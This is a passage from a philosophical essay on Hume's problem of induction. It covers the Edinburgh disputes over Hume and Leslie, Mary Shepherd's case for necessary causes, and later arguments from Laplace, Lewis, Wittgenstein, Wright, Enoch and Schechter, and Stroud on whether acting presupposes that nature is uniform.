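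Hume doesn't break the rule himself, though he can seem to, when he objects that Pyrrhonism does no lasting good and would end human life if it prevailed. He gives this as a practical reason against promoting the doubts, and doesn't infer that they are mistaken. A Pyrrhonist's starvation wouldn't count against his opinions in the way that illness counts against the mushroom eater's, because the Pyrrhonist never claimed that people can live without bread. Since Hume thought that nature would prevent the disaster, his objection has to rest mostly on the lack of lasting good.

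As part of the rule, Hume also advises philosophers to avoid the topic of dangerous consequences altogether, since raising it only makes an opponent odious. He follows this advice less well than the rest of the rule. A defender could say that it applies to disputes about whether an opinion is true, while in the passage on Pyrrhonism Hume is asking whether an opinion is worth promoting. That seems right, but the Edinburgh ministers could have used the same defence, by leaving open whether Hume was right about causation and asking only what good would come of teaching his views to students.

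### Truth, conduct and teaching

Hume's account of causation raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether believing it would change how people behave, and whether universities should teach it. His critics often wrote as if the same answer applied to all three. But a doctrine might do harm even if it is true, and a false one might be harmless or even worth teaching as an instructive mistake.

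The critics offered very little evidence that doubt about causation made people behave worse. The accuser of 1745 supported his charges with quotations from the *Treatise* and named nobody whom the book had made worse. Beattie argued about the basis of virtue. In 1805 Henry Grieve, one of the ministers, predicted that young men with "infidel principles" would grow bolder if Leslie's side won. But when the council considered letters supporting Leslie's abilities and good character, the ministers present refused to listen.

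Leslie's later life does not support the ministers' fears, though one life is weak evidence. He taught at Edinburgh until he died in 1832, and in the 1810s his mathematics lectures always drew at least a hundred students. Morrell describes him as vain and unattractively fond of money, but also as a warm friend and a reliable relative. The ministers may well have been right that he was an atheist. Morrell says he already was one in the mid-1790s, well before he published the note, and does not trace his atheism to Hume.

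The evangelicals are a more useful case. According to Morrell, they embraced Hume's view of causation when they supported Leslie in 1805. Yet in 1819 leading evangelicals opposed his move to the chair of natural philosophy because of his atheism, so accepting Hume's view had evidently not made them indifferent to religion. This evidence is also limited, because they had a party interest in defending Leslie and may not have held the view very firmly. We also cannot infer from the behaviour of a few ministers and professors how the view would affect a whole society over several generations.

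The doctrine is also unlikely to have much effect on everyday conduct, because a doctrine usually changes what people do by changing what they expect or want. Brown pointed out that, on Hume's theory, we still expect fire to warm us and food to satisfy us. Hume also argues that morality needs regular connections between motives and actions. Laws work through rewards and punishments, which would be useless if they did not regularly influence people. We blame a person for an action only so far as it comes from something lasting in his character, which is why we blame people less for what they do hastily. On Hume's view, law and blame require only these regular connections, so people who accept his account of causation have no less reason to make laws or to blame criminals.

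Hume's account might still affect conduct by weakening belief in God or an immortal soul. People might then stop expecting punishment after death, and some might behave worse. This seems the most plausible version of the charge, but nobody in the three disputes tested it.

Beattie's book contains a much better argument against a harmful belief about race. Hume had written in a footnote to one of his essays that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to white people. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Beattie replied that Hume had his facts wrong, and that the conclusion would not follow even if the facts were right, since the people of Britain and France had once been "savage" too and slavery leaves people little opportunity to display genius. He also noted that the question mattered in practice because people used the belief to justify slavery. Such a belief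 can easily affect conduct because it marks out particular people for worse treatment, whereas a global doubt about causal inference does not favour any one action over another. Beattie also had reasons for thinking Hume's claim false that did not depend on the harm it did.

Whether a university should teach a doctrine depends partly on the duties of the post. The chair Hume wanted in 1745 included a duty to teach students about God, so the council could reasonably ask whether he would do that, without first deciding whether he was right about causation. A professor of mathematics had no such duty. The council itself made this contrast in 1805, when the ministers took it to court, and it claimed not to know whether Hume had ever been a candidate.

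Playfair warned that free discussion would end if writers had to answer for every inference an opponent could draw from their words. The ministers' campaign also seems to have backfired. According to the published report of the Assembly's debate, readers had largely forgotten Hume's essays for some time until the attack on Leslie drew new attention to them.

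## Mary Shepherd's case that practice needs necessary causes

Thomas Brown had told religious readers that they could accept his version of Hume's analysis without giving up any argument for God. Lady Mary Shepherd (1777–1847), a philosopher who grew up near Edinburgh, thought Hume's influence was pernicious even in Brown's version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mary Shepherd*, she learned Latin and mathematics from a private tutor and was already criticizing Hume's logic in her student essays. She published *An Essay upon the Relation of Cause and Effect* in 1824, and there is good evidence that Cambridge used one of her books as a textbook.

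Reid had defended causal beliefs as first principles that need no proof. Shepherd thought reason could prove that causes necessitate their effects, and that everyone uses this reasoning, including children and peasants who could not put it into words. If she was right, Hume relied on an argument whenever he ate bread, without noticing it.

### Why custom and instinct were not enough

In her second book, *Essays on the Perception of an External Universe* (1827), Shepherd complains that Hume puts liveliness of thought where reason ought to be. She uses dreams to explain what is wrong with this. A man who dreams of a loaf may see it as vividly as any real one and expect it to feed him. He is mistaken because, while asleep, he cannot check what he sees against where he is or how a loaf could have got there. When he wakes and realises he has been in bed all night, he knows there was no loaf. Shepherd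 thinks people who judged by appearances alone would always be in the dreamer's position.

Hume could reply that custom covers circumstances as well as appearances, since we have learned from experience that things seen in bed at night rarely nourish anyone. The example shows that sensible people consider much more than how a thing looks, but not that they do so by reason.

Shepherd also argues that scientists who take regular succession for causation will mistake two effects of a common cause for a cause and its effect, and think they have found a law of nature. Bread's whiteness regularly comes before its nourishing us, but doesn't cause the nourishment. Shepherd says that both are effects of one unknown thing, which meets first the eye and then the stomach. She criticises William Lawrence, a physiologist who had adopted Hume's account, for attributing sensation to living nerve alone, when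 experience had not shown that all nerve produces sensation or that nothing else does.

This is a good warning, but a follower of Hume can heed it too. A baker who whitens poor flour with chalk will find that flour can be white without being nourishing. He can learn from such trials which of two features that usually occur together matters, without detecting any necessity in either.

Shepherd was also dissatisfied with the appeal to instinct. She says that Reid "cuts the knot instead of untying it", because calling a belief instinctive neither gives a reason for it nor explains how it arises. She wanted a reason that would support religion as well. In her view, we infer God's existence as we infer a familiar friend's, by finding that our experience would be inconsistent without a continuing cause. If such inferences rested only on habit or instinct, so would the argument for God.

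### The argument that nothing begins of itself

Shepherd begins the 1824 essay by asking whether a thing that begins to exist must owe its existence to a cause. She avoids the word "effect" in the question because an effect is by definition something that has a cause, which would make the answer trivial. She then imagines an object beginning to exist in a blank universe, where nothing existed before. Its beginning would have to be an action that ended the blank. But the object could not perform this action, because it would have "to act for itself" before it existed, and there is nothing else to perform it. She concludes that nothing can begin to exist without a cause.

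The difficulty is the claim that a beginning is an action. Hume could say that for an object to begin is just for it not to exist at one moment and to exist at the next, which doesn't require anyone to perform an action. Martha Bolton and Jeremy Fantl both find the argument circular, since someone who denies that beginnings need causes will also deny that they need something to bring them about.

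The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to rescue Shepherd's argument. Samuel Rickless compares existing with activities such as walking and singing. A walk begins only if someone starts to walk, so perhaps an existence begins only if something starts it. But this treats existing as something an object does, and Hume held that thinking of an object is the same as thinking of it as existing. Jessica Wilson takes Shepherd to be spelling out the old intuition that nothing comes from nothing. On her account, something must bring about the change from non-existence to existence, and this view is plausible and no worse supported than its rival. That seems a reasonable defence of the principle that whatever begins to exist has a cause, but it gives up Shepherd's claim that denying the principle is a contradiction.

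Hume never claimed that things begin without causes. He could accept Shepherd's principle that everything that begins has a cause and still ask why bread should go on having the effects it has had so far.

### Why like causes must have like effects

Shepherd's answer depends on an unusual account of causation. Hume held that a cause comes before its effect, whereas Shepherd held that causation happens when two or more objects unite to form a new one with qualities that none of them had separately. For example, when someone pours vinegar into milk, the mixture separates into curds and whey. The vinegar and the milk existed earlier, but the whole cause of the curdling is their union, and the new qualities exist as soon as the union does. She therefore says that cause and effect are simultaneous, and that "they are but different words for the same Essence".

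Hume argued that if causes and effects existed at the same time, everything would happen at once. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mary Shepherd* gives Shepherd the reply that objects last for some time and move about before they meet. Drops of paint, for example, take time to reach a canvas, although the coloured surface exists as soon as they land. Events can therefore follow one another even though each union of objects has its effect immediately.

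This account also explains the necessity. A thing's qualities belong to its nature, so without them it would be something else. Shepherd says that fire must burn as surely as it must be red, "otherwise the red object were not fire". She treats Hume's imaginary snow the same way. Something that falls from the clouds, looks like snow and tastes of salt may be possible, but it would not be snow, and something must have made it different.

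Her argument that like causes must have like effects combines this account with the first principle. Suppose we add identical vinegar in the same way to two identical samples of milk, and only one curdles. Either something caused this difference, in which case the two trials were not alike, or the difference began of itself, which Shepherd thinks she has shown to be impossible. So one careful experiment can establish what a certain kind of thing will always do. Hume observed that a hundred uniform cases convince us more than one does. Shepherd can explain this by saying that a single case often leaves us unsure which circumstances mattered.

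But the argument needs more than the principle that everything has a cause. Suppose a cause could produce either of two effects, and nothing settled which. Whichever effect occurred would have a cause, but exactly similar causes could have different effects. Shepherd rules this out by treating the difference between two effects as a further thing that needs its own cause. That follows if causes completely determine their effects, as she thinks they do, but someone who believes that some causes leave their effects partly to chance doesn't have to agree.

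### From sensations to external objects

The first part of the 1827 book, an essay on "the academical or sceptical philosophy", applies these principles to external objects. Shepherd agrees with Hume that we are directly conscious only of our own sensations, and that these exist only while we have them. She asks how we can know of things that continue to exist unperceived, outside our minds and independently of us.

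She answers the question about continued existence first. A man who walks past a house and a tree can see them again by retracing his steps. His earlier sensations have ended, and the new ones cannot begin of themselves, so something must cause them. He can turn back whenever he likes, and the house is always "ready to appear". Unless something creates the house afresh each time he looks, the cause of his sensations must have been there all along.

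The cause also cannot be his mind or his eyes, because he has both with him when he is looking at something else. A third thing must therefore make the difference between seeing a house and seeing a field. It must also be independent of him, because objects change while he is not watching, and because several people can perceive the same one. Shepherd imagines five men who see a pond. If the pond existed only in their minds, there would be five ponds, but the men find only one to walk round.

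Shepherd thinks that the pond's colour and shape, as we experience them, are effects it has on us, and that we know the pond itself only as their cause. But differences among effects require differences among causes, so we can learn how external things are related. She compares sensations to the signs in algebra, which let us reason about quantities we do not know. This gives her an answer to Hume's argument about the table that seems to shrink as we move away. She thinks that what we call a table is the joint product of something outside us, our sense organs and our mind, so a change in its apparent size doesn't show that nothing external is there.

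The argument is strong against someone who accepts her causal principle but thinks sensations have no causes outside the mind. It is weaker against Berkeley, who agreed that our perceptions have an external cause but thought it was God. The principle that nothing begins of itself is consistent with both a lasting house and a God who supplies the right sensations whenever anyone looks. Shepherd's only answer to the suggestion that God might give a madman's senses such regular replies is that it would be absurd to suppose a miracle for the purpose.

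She also admits a gap in her argument. Whatever causes a person's particular sensations might be so closely connected with whatever gives him the power to have any that the universe would end when he died. Shepherd finds this inconceivable, but writes that "I hardly dare say we can perfectly demonstrate the contrary". She compares the choice to deciding whether the sun goes round the earth or the earth round the sun, where people choose one view and never doubt it afterwards.

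A further worry is that her two books argue in a circle, because she uses causation to prove that external objects exist and then uses external objects to explain how causes act. McRobert, in *Mary Shepherd's Two Senses of Necessary Connection*, thinks the distinction between perceived and unperceived objects helps answer this worry. Unperceived objects produce effects when they unite, and this is one kind of necessary connection. The other holds between the successive effects of one object, such as the look of bread and the nourishment that follows. Shepherd herself replies that a child can grasp from changes in his sensations that nothing begins of itself, before he has any belief about external things. He would then need external objects only to understand how causes work, not to know that causes exist.

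### What Hume's conduct shows

Shepherd turns to Hume's conduct just after she admits the gap in her proof. She says Hume saw that Berkeley's doctrine led to "so monstrous a conclusion", namely that the universe might end with a single mind. She says he accepted the doctrine while confessing that he never acted as if he believed it. This is unfair to Hume, who denied that we can prove there are external objects but did not claim that there are none. She is more careful about the confession, which she says "adds no strength to their doctrine" and may encourage a less learned person to look for the step that Hume and Berkeley left out.

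She therefore treats the conflict between Hume's philosophy and his behaviour as a sign that his reasoning may contain a mistake, and then tries to find it. This is a better use of practice than Reid's story of the post. An engineer who calculates that a bridge cannot stand should check the calculations if the bridge is standing. But the engineer can see the bridge, whereas Hume's conduct shows only what he believes, and he had already explained why he would believe it without an argument. Hume's confession therefore gives Shepherd a reason to look for a missing step, but her case depends on whether she has found one.

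The consequences she attributes to the sceptical philosophy are mostly intellectual and religious. She writes that Hume turned Berkeley's opinions, which Berkeley had meant as a foundation for belief in God, into a source of "universal scepticism", and she hopes to stop those opinions from supplying arguments for atheism. She also alleges a practical confusion, because we call things useful or harmful on the assumption that they have powers when we are not perceiving them. Water can drown a person who has not yet fallen in, but if only sensations existed, drowning would be only a sensation in the mind. However, a follower of Berkeley would still expect that sensation and keep away from the water's edge, as with Reid's post.

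Shepherd does not treat any of these consequences as proof that the doctrine is false. She criticises people for "keeping up a false philosophy in order to avoid the consequences of truth", which is close to Hume's rule about dangerous opinions. She also grants that ordinary people, before philosophy disturbs them, walk blindly but with "sufficient security for every ordinary purpose of life". She thinks reason supports what people do, but she does not think they need a philosopher's analysis to do it safely.

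### How to recognise a loaf

On Shepherd's account, if this loaf has the same nature as the earlier ones, it must nourish a body in the same condition as before. But if, as Hume said, secret powers can change while appearances stay the same, we cannot tell from how the loaf looks whether it has that nature.

Shepherd answers that we should also consider how it was made. The appearance of a thing is a sign of its hidden powers if the thing seems to have come about by a method that must produce things of that kind. Her argument about bread then goes as follows:

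1. Like ingredients, combined in like circumstances, form things with like natures.
2. The baker made this loaf from the same ingredients as the earlier ones and in the same way.
3. Nothing has happened since to make it different.
4. So this loaf has the same nature as the earlier ones.
5. The earlier loaves nourished bodies like mine.
6. So this loaf will nourish me.

If we grant her principle that like causes have like effects, the first premise is true and the conclusion follows. The second and third premises are the problem. Suppose the baker bought his flour from the mill that has been making the neighbours ill. He followed his usual recipe, and the flour looked and felt as it always does. There was a cause of the difference, as Shepherd says there must be, but the baker did not know about it. He could ask how the miller made the flour, but the miller would have to judge the grain, and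 the farmer the seed. At each stage someone has to decide from what he can observe that one thing has the same hidden nature as another. Nobody can observe that there is no hidden cause of difference, either. We infer from experience that there probably isn't one, because such causes have been rare or have usually left some trace.

In a passage from her 1824 essay, reproduced in *Lady Mary Shepherd on Hume's Account of Causation* (2014), Shepherd accuses Hume of shifting from the relation of cause and effect, which he was supposed to be examining, to "the criterion for ascertaining the presence of like Causes". She argues that he showed only that things which look alike may not be like causes, which is consistent with her view that like causes must have like effects. She adds that Hume himself relies on causation when he supposes that nature might alter its course and so change a thing's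 secret powers.

These are good objections to anyone who infers from Hume's examples that causes do not necessitate their effects. But Hume's question about bread was about the criterion for identifying it. Given Shepherd's principle, we know what must happen once we have correctly identified a loaf. We then need induction to identify the loaf rather than to predict what it will do. She comes close to saying this when she writes that dreams raise a doubt about external objects only because it is hard to know, before trying a thing, whether it will do what its appearance leads us to expect. She adds that we face the same difficulty "in all with which we have to do".

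Shepherd also says that past regularity justifies a proportionate reliance on the future, unless we observe an interference or have reason to think one possible. Even perfect regularity would not amount to a demonstration, because we do not know what has caused it, and what regularly happens in one country or age may not happen in another. She uses this point to defend miracles. Borrowing Hume's words, she says that nature keeps us "at a great distance from all her secrets", so a hidden cause may produce a singular event without breaking any real law. But a hidden cause could also spoil bread, so Shepherd cannot use our ignorance of causes against Hume on miracles and then ignore it in her argument about bread.

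Her principle still makes some progress against global doubt. If it is true, bread cannot stop nourishing people for no reason. Every failure has a cause, so it makes sense to look for one, as the neighbours do when they ask where the miller got his grain. But a sceptic can restate the global doubt in her terms and ask how we know that no hidden cause is about to change everything, since the necessity of causes does not make such a change any less likely.

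Walter Ott has objected that the principle is empty, because if a loaf failed to nourish, we would say it was not the same kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Shepherd's definitions of kinds describe actual things, whose origins and effects people have learned from experience. This reply answers the charge that she was only defining words, but we still can't tell from it whether the next loaf fits the definition.

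The best defence on this point comes from Tanner (2022), who adds a principle of parsimony, that we should not recognise more natural kinds than we need. Suppose that two loaves look alike, come from the same oven and have behaved alike so far. If we said they had different natures, without any evidence of it, we would be adding a kind that explains nothing we have observed. So we should treat them as one kind, and by Shepherd's principle we should then expect the same effects from both. This gives us a reason to expect nourishment, though Hume would not have accepted it as an argument from reason or experience.

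Parsimony counts against supposing that there is an unknown kind of loaf that looks like bread but turns poisonous on certain days. It counts much less against supposing that a loaf contains bad flour, because we already know that bad flour exists. The appeal to parsimony also needs a reason to expect nature to have few kinds. If the reason is that simple classifications have worked well so far, the argument is inductive. If we may assume without evidence that nature has few kinds, that assumption is an entitlement like the one Crispin Wright claims for the uniformity principle.

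It is doubtful, then, that practice needs necessary causes in particular. If one neighbour agrees with Shepherd and a second agrees with Brown that causation is only regular sequence, both will still want to know where the flour came from and whether anyone has been ill, and they will eat or refuse the loaf on the same evidence. Shepherd might say that the second neighbour cannot explain how he acts at all. Daoust (2022) argues in *Shepherd on Causal Necessity and Human Agency* that Shepherd's theory makes people the necessary causal sources of their own actions. But if the second neighbour's hand regularly moves when he decides to reach for the bread, he can plan his dinner on that basis, whether or not anything more connects the decision with the movement.

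## The argument that acting presupposes uniformity

Shepherd's two neighbours disagree about whether causes necessitate their effects, but both expect bread to go on feeding people, and both act on that expectation. So acting may commit a person only to the kind of regularity that the uniformity principle describes, which is weaker than causal necessity. Several twentieth-century philosophers tried to defend induction on this basis. Reid had treated the fact that people need a belief to conduct their lives as a sign that it was a first principle. The later writers mostly try to explain why needing a belief, or something like a belief, would entitle anyone to it.

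### From means and ends to regularities

A simple version of the argument has three premises:

1. Someone who acts for an end treats what she does as a means to that end.
2. To treat an act as a means is to expect it to bring about the end, or at least to make the end more likely.
3. Such an expectation is reasonable only if past cases are a guide to new ones.
4. So someone who acts reasonably for an end relies on past cases being a guide to new ones.

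The first two premises mostly spell out what acting for an end involves. The expectation of success can be slight, as when a patient tries a drug that helps one person in fifty. The premise about past cases is more doubtful, because people also base their expectations on dreams, oracles and hunches. A woman who trusts an oracle because it was right before is relying on past cases. But she might trust it without any such reason, and say that this trust is as basic as other people's trust in experience. To defend the premise against her, we need to consider what happens to a decision when past cases are given no weight.

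### What ten loaves are worth

Suppose a woman has eaten ten loaves, all of which nourished her, and is deciding whether to eat an eleventh. If every loaf either nourishes or poisons, there are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, possible sequences of eleven loaves. Someone who wanted to assume nothing about uniformity might give every sequence the same weight. Her experience rules out all but two of them, which differ only in whether the eleventh loaf nourishes or poisons her. These have equal weight, so the chance that the loaf will nourish her is 1/2. It was also 1/2 before she had eaten any bread, and it would be 1/2 after a thousand good loaves, so on this weighting she learns nothing from her past meals about whether the next loaf will nourish her.

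The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace (1749–1827) gave a rule that would let her learn. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). She has had ten nourishing loaves out of ten, so the chance is 11/12. One way to get this figure is to give equal weight to the twelve possible totals of nourishing loaves, from none to eleven, and then divide the weight of each total equally among the sequences that have it. Only one sequence contains eleven nourishing loaves, so it gets the full 1/12. Eleven sequences contain exactly ten, so each gets 1/132. Two sequences fit her experience, the one in which every loaf nourishes and the one in which only the last does not. Their weights are 1/12 and 1/132, so the odds are eleven to one that the next loaf will nourish her.

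Now suppose that eating is worth +10 to her if the loaf nourishes and −50 if it poisons, and that refusing is worth 0. The value of eating is then:

- with equal weight for every sequence, 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−50) = −20
- with Laplace's rule, 11/12 × 10 + 1/12 × (−50) = +5

So she should refuse the loaf if she uses the equal weighting and eat it if she uses Laplace's. With these values, eating is worthwhile whenever the chance of nourishment is above 5/6. Laplace's rule gives a chance of exactly 5/6 after four good loaves and 6/7 after five.

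Neither weighting is neutral. Giving every sequence equal weight amounts to being certain that the loaves behave like tosses of a fair coin. Laplace's rule favours uniform sequences before she has eaten anything, giving the sequence of eleven nourishing loaves about 171 times the weight it has under equal weighting. Hume would ask what supports that preference, and the calculation provides no support for it.

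The equal-weight reasoner's apparent reason to refuse the bread depends on experience. We valued refusing at 0 because people who skip a meal have usually been none the worse for it, and she isn't entitled to use that information if past cases count for nothing. For all she can tell, going without bread may nourish her or poison her. If these are equally likely and we value them as before, refusing is also worth −20, and she has no reason to prefer either course.

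This supports the premise about past cases well. Someone who stops relying on experience altogether does not become more cautious, because caution also depends on experience of what is dangerous. She could still trust the oracle, but then she would also have to trust it about the effects of doing nothing.

The calculation also shows that the woman can act without believing that nature is uniform, or even that this loaf will certainly nourish her. She only needs past cases to make one option look better than another, and a chance of 5/6, with occasional bad loaves, is enough for that.

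### Lewis on belief and action

The Harvard philosopher C. I. Lewis (1883–1964) thought that part of what our beliefs about objects mean is what we would expect to experience if we acted in certain ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* (2007), he held that a statement about an object is equivalent to an indefinitely large set of conditional predictions about experience. In one of his examples, if there is a doorknob in front of me, and I were to seem to see it and to seem to reach out and grasp it, I would probably feel something hard and round. He concluded that only an active being can have knowledge, and that the main use of empirical knowledge is to get us from the present to a future we want.

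If Lewis is right, a sceptic cannot accept that there is bread on the table and suspend judgement only about what will happen when he bites it, because calling it bread includes accepting that biting it would probably have certain results. His doubt about the next loaf therefore extends to the loaf he is looking at, but Lewis's view does not remove the doubt.

Lewis also saw that verification comes too late to guide an action. We find out whether the bread is good by eating it, so a belief can protect us only if it is credible beforehand. He thought that memory provides this credibility. In his view, whatever we seem to remember has some credibility just because we seem to remember it, and memories that support one another have more. He thought that this principle was part of what we mean by a world of experience, not merely a postulate that we need in order to have any knowledge, and he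 said something similar about the relevance of the past to the future. He did not count a sceptical alternative as a real one if no experience could ever reveal it.

That may answer the doubt about a demon who deceives us without leaving a trace, but Hume's doubt about induction concerns changes people would notice, such as snow beginning to burn or bread to poison. Lewis could reply that after such changes we would no longer be experiencing an empirical world in his sense. But we can't learn from a definition whether we will experience such a world tomorrow.

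### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein approached the subject through doubt and inquiry in *On Certainty*, notes from the last years of his life. In a passage that Wright (2014) uses as the epigraph to *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wittgenstein compares the things we do not doubt to hinges on which our questions turn: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." Someone who tests a sample of flour doubts the flour, but she does not doubt that there is a microscope in front of her or that the label will stay on the jar. She could check the microscope too, but only by relying on something else. He thinks this reliance belongs to the logic of investigating and is not a compromise we make because we lack the time to check everything.

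This describes local doubt well. The neighbours who suspect a mill can investigate it because they trust their eyes, their memories and each other's reports. Global doubt leaves nothing to investigate with, so we cannot treat it as an ordinary inquiry that someone has neglected to finish.

But a belief we must hold fixed in order to inquire may still be false. Wittgenstein wrote in his notes around 1950 that everyone believed it was impossible to get to the moon. People eventually gave up that belief by relying on other beliefs, including much of physics, and Wittgenstein's image of the hinge does not guarantee that those are true.

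Peter Strawson thought that Hume and Wittgenstein had made much the same discovery. In *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), he argues that we did not choose to reason inductively and cannot give it up, so arguments for and against induction as a whole are equally pointless. We can still give reasons for or against particular inferences. His view is consistent with how people act, but it is less satisfying to someone who accepts that he cannot stop reasoning inductively and wants to know whether stopping would be a mistake if he could.

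### Wright on the right to trust

Crispin Wright begins "Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?", his half of Wright and Davies's two-part *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), with a gap in the sceptic's reasoning. Hume's argument shows at most that we cannot acquire evidence for the uniformity principle without circularity. The sceptic concludes that we have no warrant for the principle at all, which follows only if evidence is the only kind of warrant. Wright proposes another kind, which he calls entitlement.

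The entitlement that matters most here comes from deliberation. Wright's argument, in outline, is this:

1. We cannot opt out of being rational agents.
2. To choose well between courses of action, an agent needs justified and true beliefs about what would happen if she took each of them.
3. Such beliefs can be true only if nature contains many lawlike regularities.
4. An agent is entitled to trust whatever has to be true for her to deliberate well, provided that she has no reason to think it false.
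5. We have no reason to think that nature lacks such regularities.
6. So we are entitled to trust that it contains them.

To get from there to induction, Wright adds that a regularity that affects what we observe will leave inductive evidence, or evidence that the regularity would explain. We know of no more reliable sign of regularities, so relying on such evidence is the best we can do.

Wright distinguishes trusting something from merely acting on the assumption that it is true. A driver may treat every other motorist as a dangerous fool without thinking that they all are. That attitude would not be enough for induction. Someone who has no opinion about whether his senses are working cannot rationally come to believe that it is snowing by looking out of the window, although he can put on a coat in case it is. Likewise, a woman who only acted as if nature were regular might eat the loaf,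 but she could not rationally believe that it will nourish her. So the entitlement has to be a right to trust, where trust excludes doubt but requires little or no evidence.

The right doesn't cover everything a person might choose to trust. Wright imagines a man who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling dice. His project presupposes that dice rolls can pick winners, but he isn't entitled to trust them, because he could easily collect evidence against the method by more secure means. Entitlement also lapses when there is a specific reason for doubt. The woman who hears about the mill may still trust that nature is full of regularities, but this doesn't entitle her to trust the loaf.

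Wright's argument from deliberation does not address Hume's other doubt. He admits that an agent choosing what to do doesn't obviously have to think of the world as made of matter, or as containing other minds. She needs her options to have predictable results, and her perceptions could follow one another predictably whatever caused them. Hume's argument about the table is therefore unaffected.

### Projects we cannot rationally give up

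Enoch and Schechter (2008), in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, defend something stronger than trust. They try to explain how people can be epistemically justified in using their most basic methods of forming beliefs, which support other methods but are not supported by any. Their main example is inference to the best explanation. After ten loaves of bread have nourished us, for instance, we infer that bread contains something our bodies can use, because that would explain the nourishment better than ten coincidences would.

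They think that some projects are rationally required, so that a person who did not engage in them would be less than fully rational. Explaining the world around us is one, and so are deciding what to do and planning for the future. A thinker has epistemic justification for using a method as basic if, for some required project:

- it is possible for her to succeed in the project by using the method
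- it is impossible for her to succeed in it if the method is ineffective

A method is ineffective if she is unable to succeed by using it. The second condition is therefore that if any other method works for her, this one does too, which allows that other methods might work. The project must also be compulsory, because a sensible person can drop an optional project, such as predicting the winners of horse races, even when a method is the only hope for it, but she cannot sensibly stop explaining things or planning for tomorrow.

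Enoch and Schechter offer their account to explain why certain methods are justified, but they think a young child can be justified in using such a method without having any beliefs about it. On this account, Hume's child with the burnt finger needs no argument for avoiding candles.

The first condition makes justification depend on what the world is like. "Possible" here means possible in circumstances fairly close to our actual ones, which Enoch and Schechter specify to exclude far-fetched cases in which mystical contemplation explains everything in a flash. But if nature were about to become thoroughly irregular, and had been close to doing so all along, we could not succeed in those nearby circumstances, and our methods would not meet the condition. Enoch and Schechter similarly concede that a person deceived by a demon may lack justification that we have, even though her situation seems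 the same to her as ours does to us. A sceptic will say that he was asking which of these situations we are in. They would answer that we can be justified without being able to settle that, and that every plausible theory of justification has to allow this in some form.

### Needing a belief and its being true

In "Transcendental Arguments" (1968), Barry Stroud objected to arguments like these, including one by Strawson, that try to refute scepticism by showing that something must be true if we are to think or speak as we do. Stroud replied that the sceptic can always say it is enough for us to *believe* it, or for it to seem true. To rule out this reply, the philosopher has to add that we could not understand a claim unless we could sometimes tell whether it was true. But that principle would refute the sceptic directly, making the argument about what our thought requires unnecessary.

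The objection plainly applies to the argument about means and ends. Someone who reaches for bread to eat must expect it to feed her. If bread turns poisonous at midnight, people who eat it at eleven and people who eat it at one will have presupposed the same thing, but only the first group will have been right.

*Successful* action does seem to need real regularities, since people have fed themselves for thousands of years and could hardly have done it by luck. This is a reason to think that nature has been regular so far, at least for anyone willing to infer explanations from results. But Hume never denied that regularity. He asked what justifies inferring from it that the next loaf of bread will nourish us.

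Most later writers accept Stroud's point and argue for something weaker than the truth of these beliefs. Strawson came to agree with Stroud and stopped trying to prove the sceptic wrong. Wright calls his strategy "damage limitation" because he concedes that we have no evidence for the principles on which our evidence depends. Enoch and Schechter try to explain justification, and a justified method can still fail. Stroud's objection refutes the claim that Hume's eating shows that nature is uniform, but it does not refute these weaker positions.

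Wright's concession raises a problem he calls leaching. If we merely trust the foundations, the same weakness might rise through everything built on them, "like rising damp". The woman would then have only a right to trust that the loaf will nourish her, not the good evidence she thought she had. Wright replies that if nature is regular enough, her ten loaves are good evidence, and she may know that the eleventh will nourish her, but she cannot claim to know that she knows. This reply saves ordinary knowledge if nature stays regular, but the sceptic was asking whether it will.

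Other critics think entitlement gives us too much. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright's proposal seems to make it easy to turn a mere entitlement to accept something into a justification for believing it. Suppose the woman trusts, without evidence, that there are laws of nature. She can then treat her meals as good evidence that it is a law that bread nourishes. From this she can deduce that there is at least one law of nature, so she now seems to have evidence for what she first took on trust. *Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* traces both kinds of trouble to the fact that ordinary beliefs entail the principles that support them. Wright denies that evidence for a claim is always evidence for what it entails. Seeing striped animals at the zoo is evidence that they are zebras, but not that they aren't cleverly disguised mules. This is plausible, and it fits the bread case too,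 since ten good meals should not be able to prove the assumption that made them count as evidence.

### Whether need can justify belief

Even if we cannot act without some belief, this may be the wrong kind of reason for holding it. Suppose, in the loaf calculation, that the woman is starving, so that refusing the loaf is worth −40 instead of 0, with the other figures unchanged. On the equal weighting, eating is still worth −20, but it is now the better choice. Her hunger gives her an excellent reason to eat because it makes refusing worse, but it doesn't change the chance that the loaf will nourish her, which is still 1/2.

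Enoch and Schechter know that their account may look like a practical justification. They reply that it covers only basic methods that are indispensable to a project reason requires, not every useful method. They connect this kind of justification with being a responsible thinker, and it would be odd to call someone irresponsible for using the only kind of method that could succeed in a task she is not free to abandon.

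They test the account with threats. Suppose someone credibly threatens to scramble your perceptions, and so ruin your attempts to explain the world, unless you start forming beliefs by some foolish method. You would have a practical reason to comply, but they do not have to say that the method becomes epistemically justified. If you adopt it because of the threat, it is not basic for you. Even if you were already using it, any success would be a side effect of the threat rather than something you achieved by the method. They admit that they might have to accept an unattractive verdict about some other example, perhaps one involving a jealous god.

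These replies deal fairly well with threats. The starving woman's case is harder to answer because it has the same structure as ours. She has to eat the bread because it is her only hope, and nobody could call her irresponsible for eating it, but we still would not say that she has a reason to think it is good. Enoch and Schechter would point out that survival, unlike explanation, is not a project that reason requires, and that eating is not a way of forming beliefs. They also argue that their kind of justification has some connection with truth, since nobody counts as a successful explainer if all her beliefs are wildly wrong. But this means only that our beliefs will be fairly accurate if we succeed, and it gives us no reason to expect success.

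So need seems able to justify relying on induction, and to explain why we are not at fault for doing so without an argument, but it does not make any inductive conclusion more likely. This difference matters less than one might think when custom has already given someone the expectation, because the argument from need then only has to show that he may keep it.

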